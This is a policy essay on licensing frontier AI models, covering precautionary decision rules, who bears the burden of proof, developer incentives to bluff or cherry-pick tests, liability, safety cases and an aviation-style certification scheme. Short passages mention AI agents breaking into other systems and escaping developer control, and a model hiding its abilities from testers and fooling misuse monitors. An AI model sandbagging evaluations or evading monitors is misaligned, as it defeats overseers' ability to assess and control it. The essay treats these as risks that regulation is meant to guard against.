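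Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that the damage is 4 per period if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If adoption is reversible, society can try AI everywhere for one period and stop if it turns out to be harmful. That is worth doing up to a 39% chance of harm. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error that would make this 61%, but 39% follows from the payoffs he gives.)

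If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn through use leads optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more. With the same numbers, a planner who sees a 20% chance of harm should begin by adopting AI in about 69% of the economy instead of all of it. A planner who sees a 28% chance should begin with about 42% instead of nothing, because early use may produce enough favorable evidence to justify wider adoption.

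| How people discover harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he describes as harms that are not unprecedented. For such harms, some early damage may be acceptable as a way to learn about the risks, but it would make little sense to learn this way that a model can help someone start a pandemic. His argument for fast adoption also depends on the government being able to withdraw AI once the harm appears, so in a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) called for reforms to make adoption more reversible.

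Environmental economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s, after critics of Arrow and Fisher pointed out that some information comes only from development itself. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but said that how people learn is an empirical question. An oil company has to drill off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, whereas biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without developing the land. The amount of development needed also matters, since a few exploratory wells may be enough.

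Developers can learn about a frontier model's risks by testing it before release and by observing how people use it afterward. Tests can show whether a model helps with known steps in making a pathogen, but it is much harder to predict how millions of people will misuse the model or come to rely on it. A license that permits release in stages and requires developers to report problems would allow both kinds of learning. A fixed six-month pause would be worse for both, because nobody would learn from use or be required to run tests.

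### Choosing without probabilities

All of this relies on probabilities. In decision theory, "uncertainty" often has a narrower meaning than usual. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it for situations where people know the possible outcomes but can't give them precise or meaningful probabilities. A regulator in that position could still compare the outcomes.

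Suppose a regulator has three options, with these payoffs:

| Option | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −100 | +10 | −100 | 100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Test, then decide | −8 | +7 | −8 | 8 |

The figures for testing could arise if the test causes a loss of 3 through expense and delay and misses 5% of dangerous models. The value of a safe model would then fall from 10 to 7. Each missed dangerous model causes a loss of 100, so the average loss from testing a dangerous model would be 3 plus 5, or 8.

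Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for releasing the model, 0 for withholding it and −8 for testing it, so a regulator following maximin would withhold it. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available. If the model is safe, withholding it falls 10 short of releasing it. If the model is dangerous, testing it falls 8 short of withholding it, and releasing it falls 100 short. Testing has the smallest maximum regret, so a regulator following minimax regret would test the model.

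Maximin therefore supports a ban more readily than a license. Withholding a model guarantees a payoff of 0, so under maximin no test is worth running if it costs anything or ever misses a danger, even if a safe model would be worth 10,000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a choice between an option with payoffs of 7 or 6 and one with payoffs of 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

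Under minimax regret, testing is the better choice here, but only narrowly, and only if the test is good enough. It stays the better choice as long as 3 plus the expected loss from missed dangers is below 10, so the test must miss fewer than 7% of dangerous models. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the test would have to miss fewer than 0.7%.

The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. Suppose 15% of safe models and 15% of dangerous ones get unclear results. Under a license, the regulator withholds these models, which lowers the payoff of testing a safe model to 5.5 but leaves the largest regret from testing at 8. If the law instead lets developers release models after unclear results, 20% of dangerous models are released. The largest regret from testing then rises to 23, and withholding the model without testing it would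 be better. In this example, minimax regret supports testing only if the developer bears the burden of proof.

But the −8 in the table is an average that depends on how often the test misses a dangerous model. A regulator who doesn't trust the 5% miss rate might list "dangerous, and the test misses it" as a separate possibility. Testing would then have a possible payoff of −103 and a largest regret of 103, so minimax regret would also favor withholding. The rule doesn't require the probability that a model is dangerous, but it supports licensing only if the tests' error rate is known, and Kaur found that laboratories seldom publish it.

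A regulator also probably does not have to give up on probabilities altogether. With the payoffs in the table, testing has the highest expected value whenever the chance of danger is between about 3% and 47%, so someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% can still agree to test the model.

Philosophers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret better expresses precaution. In Sven Ove Hansson's example, described in the encyclopedia, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate may save it, may be unnecessary or may fail, and will do some harm to animals that drink there. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Under maximin, the lake should be left alone, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the chemical is added. Under minimax regret, the chemical should be added, because the largest regret is then 5 instead of the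 7 that could result from leaving the lake alone.

Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Experience with drug approval shows that regulators easily overlook these benefits, so minimax regret seems the better rule for licensing.

### When a rival releases a similar model

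Now suppose a rival abroad will release a similar model anyway. If the model is dangerous, most of the harm happens whatever the regulator decides, but the country still gains from releasing a safe model of its own. A dangerous model that the test misses now adds only 10 to the harm, so the average loss from testing a dangerous model is 3 plus 0.5.

| Option | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
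|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −100 | +10 | −100 | 10 |
| Withhold | −90 | 0 | −90 | 10 |
| Test, then decide | −93.5 | +7 | −93.5 | 3.5 |

Maximin still favors withholding, though withholding now prevents only a tenth of the harm. Minimax regret favors testing more clearly than before and ranks a ban no higher than immediate release.

With a rival, the expected-value case for testing is weaker. Immediate release is now the best option when the chance of danger is below about 32%, up from about 3% without a rival. Testing still loses 3 if the model is safe, but its net gain if the model is dangerous falls from 92 to 6.5. Minimax regret leaves out how likely each shortfall is, so a regulator with even a rough idea of the probabilities should be wary of relying on it here.

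The table also assumes that the rival's model replaces none of the benefit. If the rival's model also supplied 90% of the benefit, and the cost of testing shrank in proportion, the original ranking would return. The choice would matter much less, though, as it does under the expected-value rule.

### When planning for the worst makes sense

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it is reasonable under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, they are:

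1. Knowledge of how likely the outcomes are is impossible or extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He also thought the conditions explained why so many people want precautions against climate change. *There is no core to precaution* responds that no single decision rule can capture precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation better match our intuitions about it.

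Frontier AI arguably meets the condition about probabilities, at least for some dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10%, but nobody can check that estimate against a record of similar events, so "extremely insecure" seems a fair description of it. Help with a known weapon is different, because testers can measure how much help a model gives.

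The condition about gains is much harder to meet. An insurance premium is a small loss, whereas permanently giving up advanced AI might mean losing treatments for diseases that kill millions of people. Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Human extinction may be such an outcome. But the July FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, and societies accept far more deaths and injuries than that for the convenience of driving. The condition is easier to meet if the regulator refuses a model for a few months, since people then lose only a few months' benefits.

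The argument can also fail when there is a rival. Maximin is attractive when some option guarantees an acceptable result. Withholding does so in the table without a rival, but its worst outcome with a rival is −90. A country that bans its own model may suffer the catastrophe anyway, without the benefits or the knowledge that building the model would have brought.

Gardiner's last condition is meant to keep people from taking precautions against a disaster just because they can imagine it. The philosopher Hopster likewise holds that a doom scenario must be at least minimally plausible to justify precautions. AI agents have already broken into another company's systems, so it is plausible enough that agents might get out of their developer's control, but some stories about what they would do next may still be implausible.

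The conditions best fit a case in which a regulator temporarily refuses to let a developer publish the parameters of a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, and no rival is about to publish an equivalent. A small share of the models above any compute threshold in the bills before Congress would fit that description.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a less extreme rule can give extra weight to the worst outcome without ignoring the others. It distinguishes worst-case rules based on missing probabilities from those based on avoiding risk, which can apply even when the probabilities are known, and argues that avoiding risk is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. In the table without a rival, a regulator who gave 40% of the weight to the worst outcome and 60% to the best would score testing at 1, withholding at 0 and release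 at −34. That regulator would be very cautious about release but would still prefer a license to a ban.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution can rule out both acting and not acting. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which even slight evidence of a threat creates something like a presumption in favor of strict regulation. He cites the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, which says that when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". He also cites the 1998 Wingspread statement by a group of environmentalists, scientists and lawyers, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

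Refusing permission can also have effects that nobody fully understands. A model that could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers could also help the hospital find security weaknesses first. If a regulator must reject any choice that could cause serious harm, it can neither approve this model nor refuse it.

Maximin and minimax regret avoid this paralysis because they rank the options, so at least one option is always no worse than the rest. A licensing law avoids it more crudely, by keeping the model off the market when the evidence is unclear. Sunstein could fairly reply that the law seems decisive because it counts the harm from releasing the model and ignores the harm from refusing a license.

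Supporters of licensing can partly answer this by pointing out that refusing a model is usually easier to undo than releasing one. This option-value argument gives a reason to treat the two errors differently, but it doesn't cover every case, because the death of a patient waiting for a treatment is also irreversible. Money spent on precautions can be impossible to recover too. Gollier and colleagues note that in Charles Kolstad's economic model, where society can't quickly cut back its spending on pollution control, strong early measures stop being the best policy.

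Whether the objection applies to licensing therefore depends on what the applicant must show. Under Romney's 2024 framework, reviewers would consider only four kinds of threat, so a developer could not answer a doubt about cyberattacks by showing how much its model helps defenders. Under Marcus's 2023 test, the benefits must outweigh the harms, so both sides of the hospital example would count. But the regulator would also have more to judge, and a new model's benefits may be as hard to prove as its safety.

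## Why the developer should pay for the proof, and whether liability would do as well

There is a case for making the developer produce the evidence about a model even if AI could never cause a catastrophe. The developer knows what went into the training data, what went wrong during training and what its staff found when they tried to make the model misbehave. It also has the computers and the people who built the model. A government laboratory would have to obtain or rebuild most of this before it could start. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say that one advantage of safety cases is that they draw on developers' expertise and resources.

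The developer's knowledge of its model and ability to test it at low cost would justify a duty to test. Denying a license when the evidence is unclear also gives the developer a reason to disclose the results. Suppose three developers have privately tested their models and got good, mixed and bad results. If the government has to prove danger, the developers with mixed and bad results do best by keeping quiet. If developers must disclose their results to get a license, the one with good results will do so, and the one with mixed results may do so too in the hope of a limited license. The developer with bad results gains nothing by applying, and the regulator can keep its model off the market without seeing those results.

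### Making bad products unprofitable to submit

The cost of the proof also affects which products companies submit. The economist Aleksey Tetenov treats approval as a game between a regulator and an applicant who knows whether its product is any good, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014). Suppose that testing and applying cost *c*, that approval earns the applicant *R*, and that a bad product passes with probability *a*. An applicant with a bad product then expects to make

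*aR* − *c*

which is a loss whenever *a* < *c*/*R*.

If *c* is $10 million and *R* is $1 billion, *c*/*R* is 1%. As long as the test passes fewer than 1% of bad products, nobody who knows that a product is bad has a financial reason to submit it. Submitting a good product with an 80% chance of passing still has an expected profit of $790 million.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a test can be too easy to deter makers of useless drugs when approval is valuable enough. In its hypothetical example, a drug trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so only effective drugs get approved. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same maker gains $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every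 effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

Tetenov's regulator plans for the worst, as maximin requires, but does not have to ban everything. It can approve products even though any test might miss a dangerous one, because the bad applicants stay away. He shows that a regulator willing to estimate the share of bad applicants should set an easier test, which would pass more good products along with a few bad ones. The stricter test suits fields where bad ideas are almost unlimited, such as school reform. Frontier models are much scarcer because they are so expensive to train. But a developer has already spent that money by the time it applies, so *c* includes only the cost of testing and applying.

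The same reasoning explains why the developer should pay. If taxpayers cover the tests, the developer's cost, *c*, falls to almost nothing, and it becomes worthwhile to submit a bad product to any test it might pass by luck. Government staff or outside experts can still run the tests, as long as the developer pays for them. Subsidies can make sense when applicants are unsure about their own products and would otherwise not test them. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes such a model, in which the regulator pays part of the cost.

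### When approval is worth billions

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the limit *c*/*R* at about 15% for an average drug in the last stage of trials. The FDA's usual standard is much stricter. The problem is very profitable drugs. Bates and colleagues calculated what a company could expect to make by testing a drug it knew to be useless, under three simplified versions of FDA practice and with trials costing $50 million in total.

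| Evidence required | Chance a useless drug passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

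The loosest version is unusual, but the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not. Bates and colleagues also object that Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat ignore these incentives when they propose relaxing the standard for deadly diseases. If 27.8% of useless pancreatic cancer drugs could pass, a $50 million trial of one would be profitable on average once approval was worth more than $180 million.

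Frontier models could have the same problem. If testing costs $10 million and a release is worth $10 billion, the tests can pass at most 0.1% of dangerous models if the cost is to deter developers from submitting models they know are dangerous. The better test in the earlier worked example missed 10%, so it would have to cost $1 billion to deter them. For the most valuable models, the cost of applying deters almost nobody, and the regulator has to rely on the test to catch the dangerous ones.

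A regulator could raise the cost of seeking approval. Tetenov shows that if applicants were certain about the quality of their products and could choose how much to spend, the regulator would do best to make them spend as much as they would earn from getting a worthless product approved. The test results would hardly matter, because only an applicant with a good product would pay. But a billion-dollar fee would shut out developers with good models and little money, and a rich developer might pay it because it was wrongly confident in its model.

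Bates and colleagues suggest limiting what approval is worth instead. Their license caps the applicant's profit, and the cap rises with the strength of the evidence. Suppose testing costs $10 million, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of a weak pass and a 0.1% chance of a strong one. If the cap is $60 million for a weak pass and $4 billion for a strong one, the developer can expect at most $6 million plus $4 million, which only covers the cost of testing. Bates and colleagues prove that when a regulator knows nothing about the mix of applicants, a license gives the best worst-case result if and only if bad products never make an expected profit under it. The FDA doesn't cap profits. A license that starts with a few customers and expands as evidence comes in would have some of the effect of a cap.

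The law could also punish a developer whose model later proves dangerous. If the developer expects to lose *D* on average after a false approval, bluffing is unprofitable when *a*(*R* − *D*) < *c*. With the 10% test, an application that costs $10 million and a release worth $10 billion, *D* would have to exceed $9.9 billion.

### Developers who do not know

These calculations assume that the developer knows its model is dangerous, but often it will not. In the example of a release worth $1 billion, a test that passes only 0.5% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones would deter a developer who is certain that its model is dangerous. But a developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is safe would apply, for an expected profit of about $35 million. If many developers applied with models that each had a 5% chance of being safe, about 11% of the approved models would be dangerous.

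Tetenov proves that the rule can also work for unsure applicants, provided worse products are sufficiently easier to catch and profits do not rise ever more steeply with quality. Neither condition is safe to assume for frontier AI. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts can be as hard to find as a minor one that is equally rare, and a company may hope that one outstanding model will win it most of the market. In Tetenov's counterexample, an innovator tests an idea that is 90% likely to be harmful because it has a small chance of earning a very large profit.

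### Choosing which tests to report

A developer that has to prove safety also has a reason to look for favorable evidence. It might run many tests and report the best one, or stop testing once the results look good. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of passing a test, and its developer runs 20 independent versions of the test. The developer has about an 18% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

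Whether this makes bluffing profitable depends on what each attempt costs. If each one costs another $10 million, the developer has made 20 bad bets. If the developer pays $10 million to set up the test and can then rerun it for almost nothing, an 18% chance at $1 billion is an excellent bet. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that the less research costs rise with the number of hypotheses tested, the more regulators should correct for that number. If all the costs are fixed, one suitable correction is to divide the permitted error among the tests, so that each of the 20 could pass only 0.05% of bad products. AI testing is often close to this case, because rerunning a set of prompts is cheap.

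Tests for danger are also easier to game than trials of whether a drug works. A drug company that runs a sloppy trial may miss a real benefit and lose its approval, but an AI developer passes by finding nothing, so a half-hearted search helps it. In 2023, Blumenthal described a company that used graduate students for biological testing. That company would have had an easier time showing its model was safe than Anthropic, which used leading experts.

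The usual remedies resemble the rules for drug trials. Developers would register their tests and pass marks in advance and report every result, including those from tests they abandoned. A regulator could choose the testers, keep some questions secret and give the testers a version of the model without its safeguards. Penalties for hiding results would help, as would protection for employees who report it. A determined developer could still try the tests informally first and register only the ones it expected to pass, which is a good reason to have someone else choose some of the tests.

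### Paying for harm instead

Liability also makes use of what developers know, without a licensing agency. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard model. If a company spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident that does harm *h* is then *p*(*x*), the expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that always has to pay *h* bears this whole cost, so it takes the level of care that minimizes it. The court only needs to observe the harm. Under a negligence rule, the court also has to decide how much care was enough, and a company that meets this standard has no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does.

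Developers know more than regulators about the risks of their own systems, which in some economic models favors liability over regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) assumes that a regulator can't tell which companies are riskiest and so sets one standard for all of them. The safer companies then spend too much on care and the riskier ones too little. Under liability, each company can adjust its care to its own risk. A license that depends on evidence about each AI model avoids some of this problem, but only if the developer discloses what it knows.

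*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two systems on four considerations: whether companies or regulators know more about the risks, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Regulation does better when companies couldn't pay or wouldn't be sued.

For frontier AI, the limit on what companies can pay matters most. If a company's assets are *y* and the chance of a suit is *q*, it minimizes

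*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and its assets. Suppose a safeguard that costs $100 million would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. On average, it would save society $5 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets that was sure to be sued would save itself $500 million, so it would buy the safeguard. A company with $10 billion would save $50 million and would not. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, neither company would buy it, though society would still want them to.

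Raising damages would not help, because neither company could pay the damages it already faced. Insurance might help, if some insurer could pay $1 trillion. An insurer that could observe a company's precautions would charge more for a risky model, so the developer would have to prove to the insurer that its model was safe. If the insurer couldn't observe those precautions, full coverage would remove much of the developer's reason to be careful.

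Victims may be unable to sue if they can't trace the harm to a developer. An attacker might have learned to make a pathogen from a model or from a textbook, and if someone runs an open-weight model privately, its developer may have no record of the use. Courts can make up for a low chance of suit by raising damages to *h*/*q*, the harm divided by the chance of suit, but then a smaller harm is enough to exhaust the company's assets.

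Liability also depends on what developers expect. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that taxes meant to make developers bear AI's social costs fall short, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. The threat of damages has a similar weakness, since a developer who is sure its model is harmless will ignore the threat. The paper proposes that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a sandbox trial and use the results to decide whether to release the model publicly or withdraw it.

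Cost is the best argument for liability. Regulators have to check everyone, while courts look only at cases where harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) models both approaches and shows that this difference makes the negligence rule cheaper to enforce than regulation and lets courts examine conduct in more detail. Lawsuits are still expensive. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Companies release few frontier models, so the cost of reviewing each one would be small compared with the possible harm. That would not be true of the many ordinary products built on them.

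On these criteria, liability is suited to harms such as defamation or bad legal advice, and prior approval is suited to a model that might help someone kill a great many people. In Shavell's model, using both is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of damages leads riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. But if companies could pay for only a small part of the harm, liability would add nothing, and the standard would have to be as high as it would be without liability.

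### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

*Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies a product that people keep learning about after its launch. A firm pays for tests, decides whether to launch, and may later withdraw the product if evidence of harm accumulates. Without regulation, the firm launches immediately and never withdraws the product, because it earns the same profit whether or not the product is harmful.

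The best mix of rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If the firm captured all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm would give the ideal result without a license. If others get some of the benefit, full liability makes the firm too cautious, because it bears all the losses but receives only part of the gains. When the benefit to others is small, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal and use some liability to discourage excessive testing of doubtful products. When it is large, the regulator should drop liability and relax both standards so that firms keep looking for useful products.

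Henry and colleagues find roughly this pattern in American practice. Makers of ordinary products face little prior review but a serious threat of lawsuits. Aircraft makers face both fairly lenient certification and liability, while drug makers face clinical trials and are seldom held liable. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval protected a medical device maker from suits, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it held that approval did not protect a drug maker.

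AI companies could use this economic model to argue for easy approval and immunity from lawsuits, since an AI system that speeds up medical research would benefit many people who never paid for it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer likewise find that replacing lawsuits with regulation may be efficient when an activity's social returns exceed the expected harm from too few precautions. But Henry and colleagues' main model assumes that harm builds up steadily until the firm withdraws the product, and nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight AI model. It also assumes that the firm pays whatever liability the law sets, though no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and that all test results are public, though developers can hide them.

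Immunity would also make bluffing more profitable, because a developer that got a dangerous model approved would keep all the proceeds. If Congress did grant immunity with a license, it should at least exclude any developer that withheld test results.

### Unlawful until justified

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would reverse the burden of proof for harms far short of a catastrophe. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they propose "a presumption of unlawfulness for high-risk models", which a developer could overcome only by showing that its model was not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they argue for a license, saying that governments have relied too heavily on acting after the fact and that foreseeable problems have harmed vulnerable people who had little or no recourse.

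In Shavell's terms, their case depends mainly on whether victims would sue. Many companies could afford to compensate a rejected job applicant, but the applicant may never learn that a program made the decision, or that it treats similar people worse. The loss may also be smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, and Shavell points out that nobody will sue then, even if the company could have prevented the harm for a hundredth of the victim's loss.

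Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard "may not seem administrable now", because firms of all sizes already use AI. They would start with the biggest companies' worst uses of AI, and bring in small companies and milder uses later or not at all. That would make the workload more manageable, but a small company's discriminatory hiring program could stay on the market for years.

Another objection is that a less drastic reform might solve much of the problem. Congress could require companies to tell people when a program has made a decision about them, and shift the burden of proof in court so that a company facing a plausible complaint would have to justify its system. Products that nobody complained about could stay on sale without a license. But someone would have to be harmed first, notice it and complain. That may be tolerable for a rejected loan application, because a court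 can order compensation, but it is less tolerable for a medical program that misses cancers.

Setting the standard is also difficult. A hiring program that makes mistakes may still be fairer than the managers it would replace, who don't need a license to review applications. If the law compared the program with a perfect one, it could keep a fairer system off the market and leave applicants worse off.

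In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski argues that risk regulation tends to focus on improving AI systems, when regulators should also consider whether the systems are too harmful to use at all. For example, a company might prove that its facial recognition system identifies people of every race equally well, and get a license over the objections of people who don't want any system to identify them in the street, however accurate it is.

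## What would count as showing that a model is safe

Critics of licensing often object that nobody can prove a general-purpose AI system safe, because people use the same model for thousands of purposes and no set of tests covers them all. On this view, a regulator that insisted on proof would never approve a model, which would make the license a ban, while one that accepted less would collect some test results and approve the model with little scrutiny. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) warns of both outcomes. Rules that nobody can feasibly comply with may turn into "window dressing", and overly onerous license requirements may work as a partial ban.

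The objection is right about certainty, but regulators of other dangerous products don't require it. The EU's highest court refused to interpret chemicals law as requiring it. *Certified Safe* notes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a rocket launch if the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic releases and blast is no more than 0.0001. At that limit, 10,000 launches would cause one casualty on average. A company can meet or miss this limit, so the rule neither bans launches nor approves them automatically.

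Engineers can calculate where the pieces of a rocket would fall, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for a language model. A stated level of risk gives the developer something it could in principle show, but it still has to connect its test results to that number.

### A short safety case

A safety case is one way to make the connection. According to Buhl and colleagues, it has an objective, such as keeping a risk below a set level; arguments that the system meets that objective; evidence for those arguments; and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the arguments hold. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise, so the format puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer must also show results, not just that it followed good procedures, which is roughly what the Blumenthal-Hawley framework asked for.

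Buhl and colleagues sketch a standard under which a model is too dangerous if it has at least a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The strictest nuclear standard that Russell described to the Senate uses the same odds. Such a figure has to come from an argument, because confirming it by watching the model in use would take about 30 million years without a disaster.

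Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model through its website, and the regulator worries that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. With invented numbers, the developer's case might look like this:

| Argument | Evidence | Doubt left over |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't give serious help | Experts test a version without safeguards, and novices attempt harmless practice tasks with and without it | 2% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability |
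| If it can, the safeguards keep people from getting that help | Hired testers spend weeks trying to get around the safeguards | 10% chance that a would-be attacker gets around them within a year |
| If someone does get the help, it isn't enough | Specialists assess what materials and skills the attacker would still need | 1% chance that the attacker succeeds because of the model |

A disaster requires all three arguments to fail. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.01, or one in 50,000 per year. This is 200 times the limit, although every line of the table looks reassuring. The developer could run more tests, improve its safeguards, or ask the regulator for a higher limit, which the regulator would have to defend.

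The total also depends on whether the doubts are related. A model that hid its abilities from the testers might also fool the software that monitors for misuse. If the safeguards fail half the time in the cases where the tests missed something, the chance rises to one in 10,000. If the developer published the model's parameters, users could remove the safeguards, so the second argument would fail and the chance would be one in 5,000.

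A safety case also needs an expiry date, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

The format's main advantage is that reviewers can see where they disagree, which a set of test results doesn't show them. If one reviewer thinks the 2% should be 20%, everyone can see that this makes the risk ten times higher.

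But the numbers are judgments, and the developer proposing them wants approval. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that for rare or novel catastrophes, such estimates tend to give "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. They recommend setting limits with a margin of safety. If the plausible range in the example ran from one in 5,000 to one in 5 million, a cautious regulator would judge the model as if the risk were one in 5,000.

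Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. Critics in those industries complain that safety cases give false assurance, since good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners think they do. Better evidence may never come, because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare even without them.

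### Aircraft certification for AI models

*Certified Safe* combines a list of fixed requirements with arguments of this kind. It is the most detailed approval scheme proposed for frontier AI, and most of its structure comes from the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A proposed Federal AI Administration would oversee every model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would need the agency's consent at several points, starting before training.

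To get authorization to train, the developer would describe the model's design and training data, set out a schedule and safety measures, and show that its data centers could keep out thieves. It would also have to predict how well the model would perform at several points during training, with a range for each prediction. A board of officials and outside experts would examine the reasoning.

The more capable a developer predicts its model will be, the more protection the developer must have in place. A developer that predicts too much ability pays for security it doesn't need. If it predicts too little, the board may pause the training, for example if the model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through and was expected to improve much further. This is a clever way to regulate a model that doesn't exist yet, because the developer has to show that it understands what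 it is building.

However, the predictions may not be good enough to support it. *Certified Safe* would accept wide prediction ranges for especially novel models, where an accurate forecast would be most valuable. It also suggests basing forecasts on scaling laws, which relate computation to pretraining loss and so miss the skills that reinforcement learning adds.

While the model is training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and a plan for testing each one. The FAA's lists are specific. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must have enough power for ten minutes. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Similarly, an AI model found to be able to browse the web by itself might be required to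 obey websites' rules for automated visitors.

Each requirement should be specific and testable, and a model that meets all of them should be ready for release. *Certified Safe* doesn't list the requirements, and its author expects that the full list would be longer than the report. The requirements would vary with the planned use, so a model for a company's own staff might face fewer rules about bias than a public chatbot.

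After training, the developer would run the planned tests, trying to draw out the model's worst behavior by any method available to its users. Agency staff would watch some tests and repeat a sample of them, preferably without telling the developer which. They would also have full access to the model's internals and could run their own tests. Where no single test could show that the model met a requirement, the developer would submit a structured argument that it did, in effect a small safety case.

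If the agency still had doubts, it could ask for more evidence or reject the model in its current form. The developer could then change the model, which would mean repeating many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release. Allowing narrower releases answers much of the objection that licensing must be either a ban or a formality, because a developer that can't show a model is safe for the public may still be able to show it is safe for 50 vetted laboratories.

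Approval would come with a document stating who may use the model and how, and any other deployment would be illegal. The developer would have to report harms and near misses, admit inspectors, and retest the model as people found new ways to extend its abilities. The approval would not need regular renewal, but the agency could withdraw it or fine the developer. The developer could retrain a released model to fix a security problem without taking it offline, as long as it told the agency and, for larger changes, repeated some of the tests.

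### What its author concedes

*Certified Safe* grades twelve difficulties as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep". Five are deep, which means approval can't succeed without much more research. Two of the five concern proof, namely writing an adequate list of requirements and showing that a model meets it. The others are unapproved deployment, a compute threshold that goes out of date, and the danger of slowing American AI too much.

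The list is hard to write because somebody has to think of each danger first. FAA rules, for example, require a way for a flight attendant to get into the cockpit if the pilots collapse. Aviation regulators have had many decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, while AI regulators have had only a few years. AI models also improve so fast that most standard tests become too easy within a few years.

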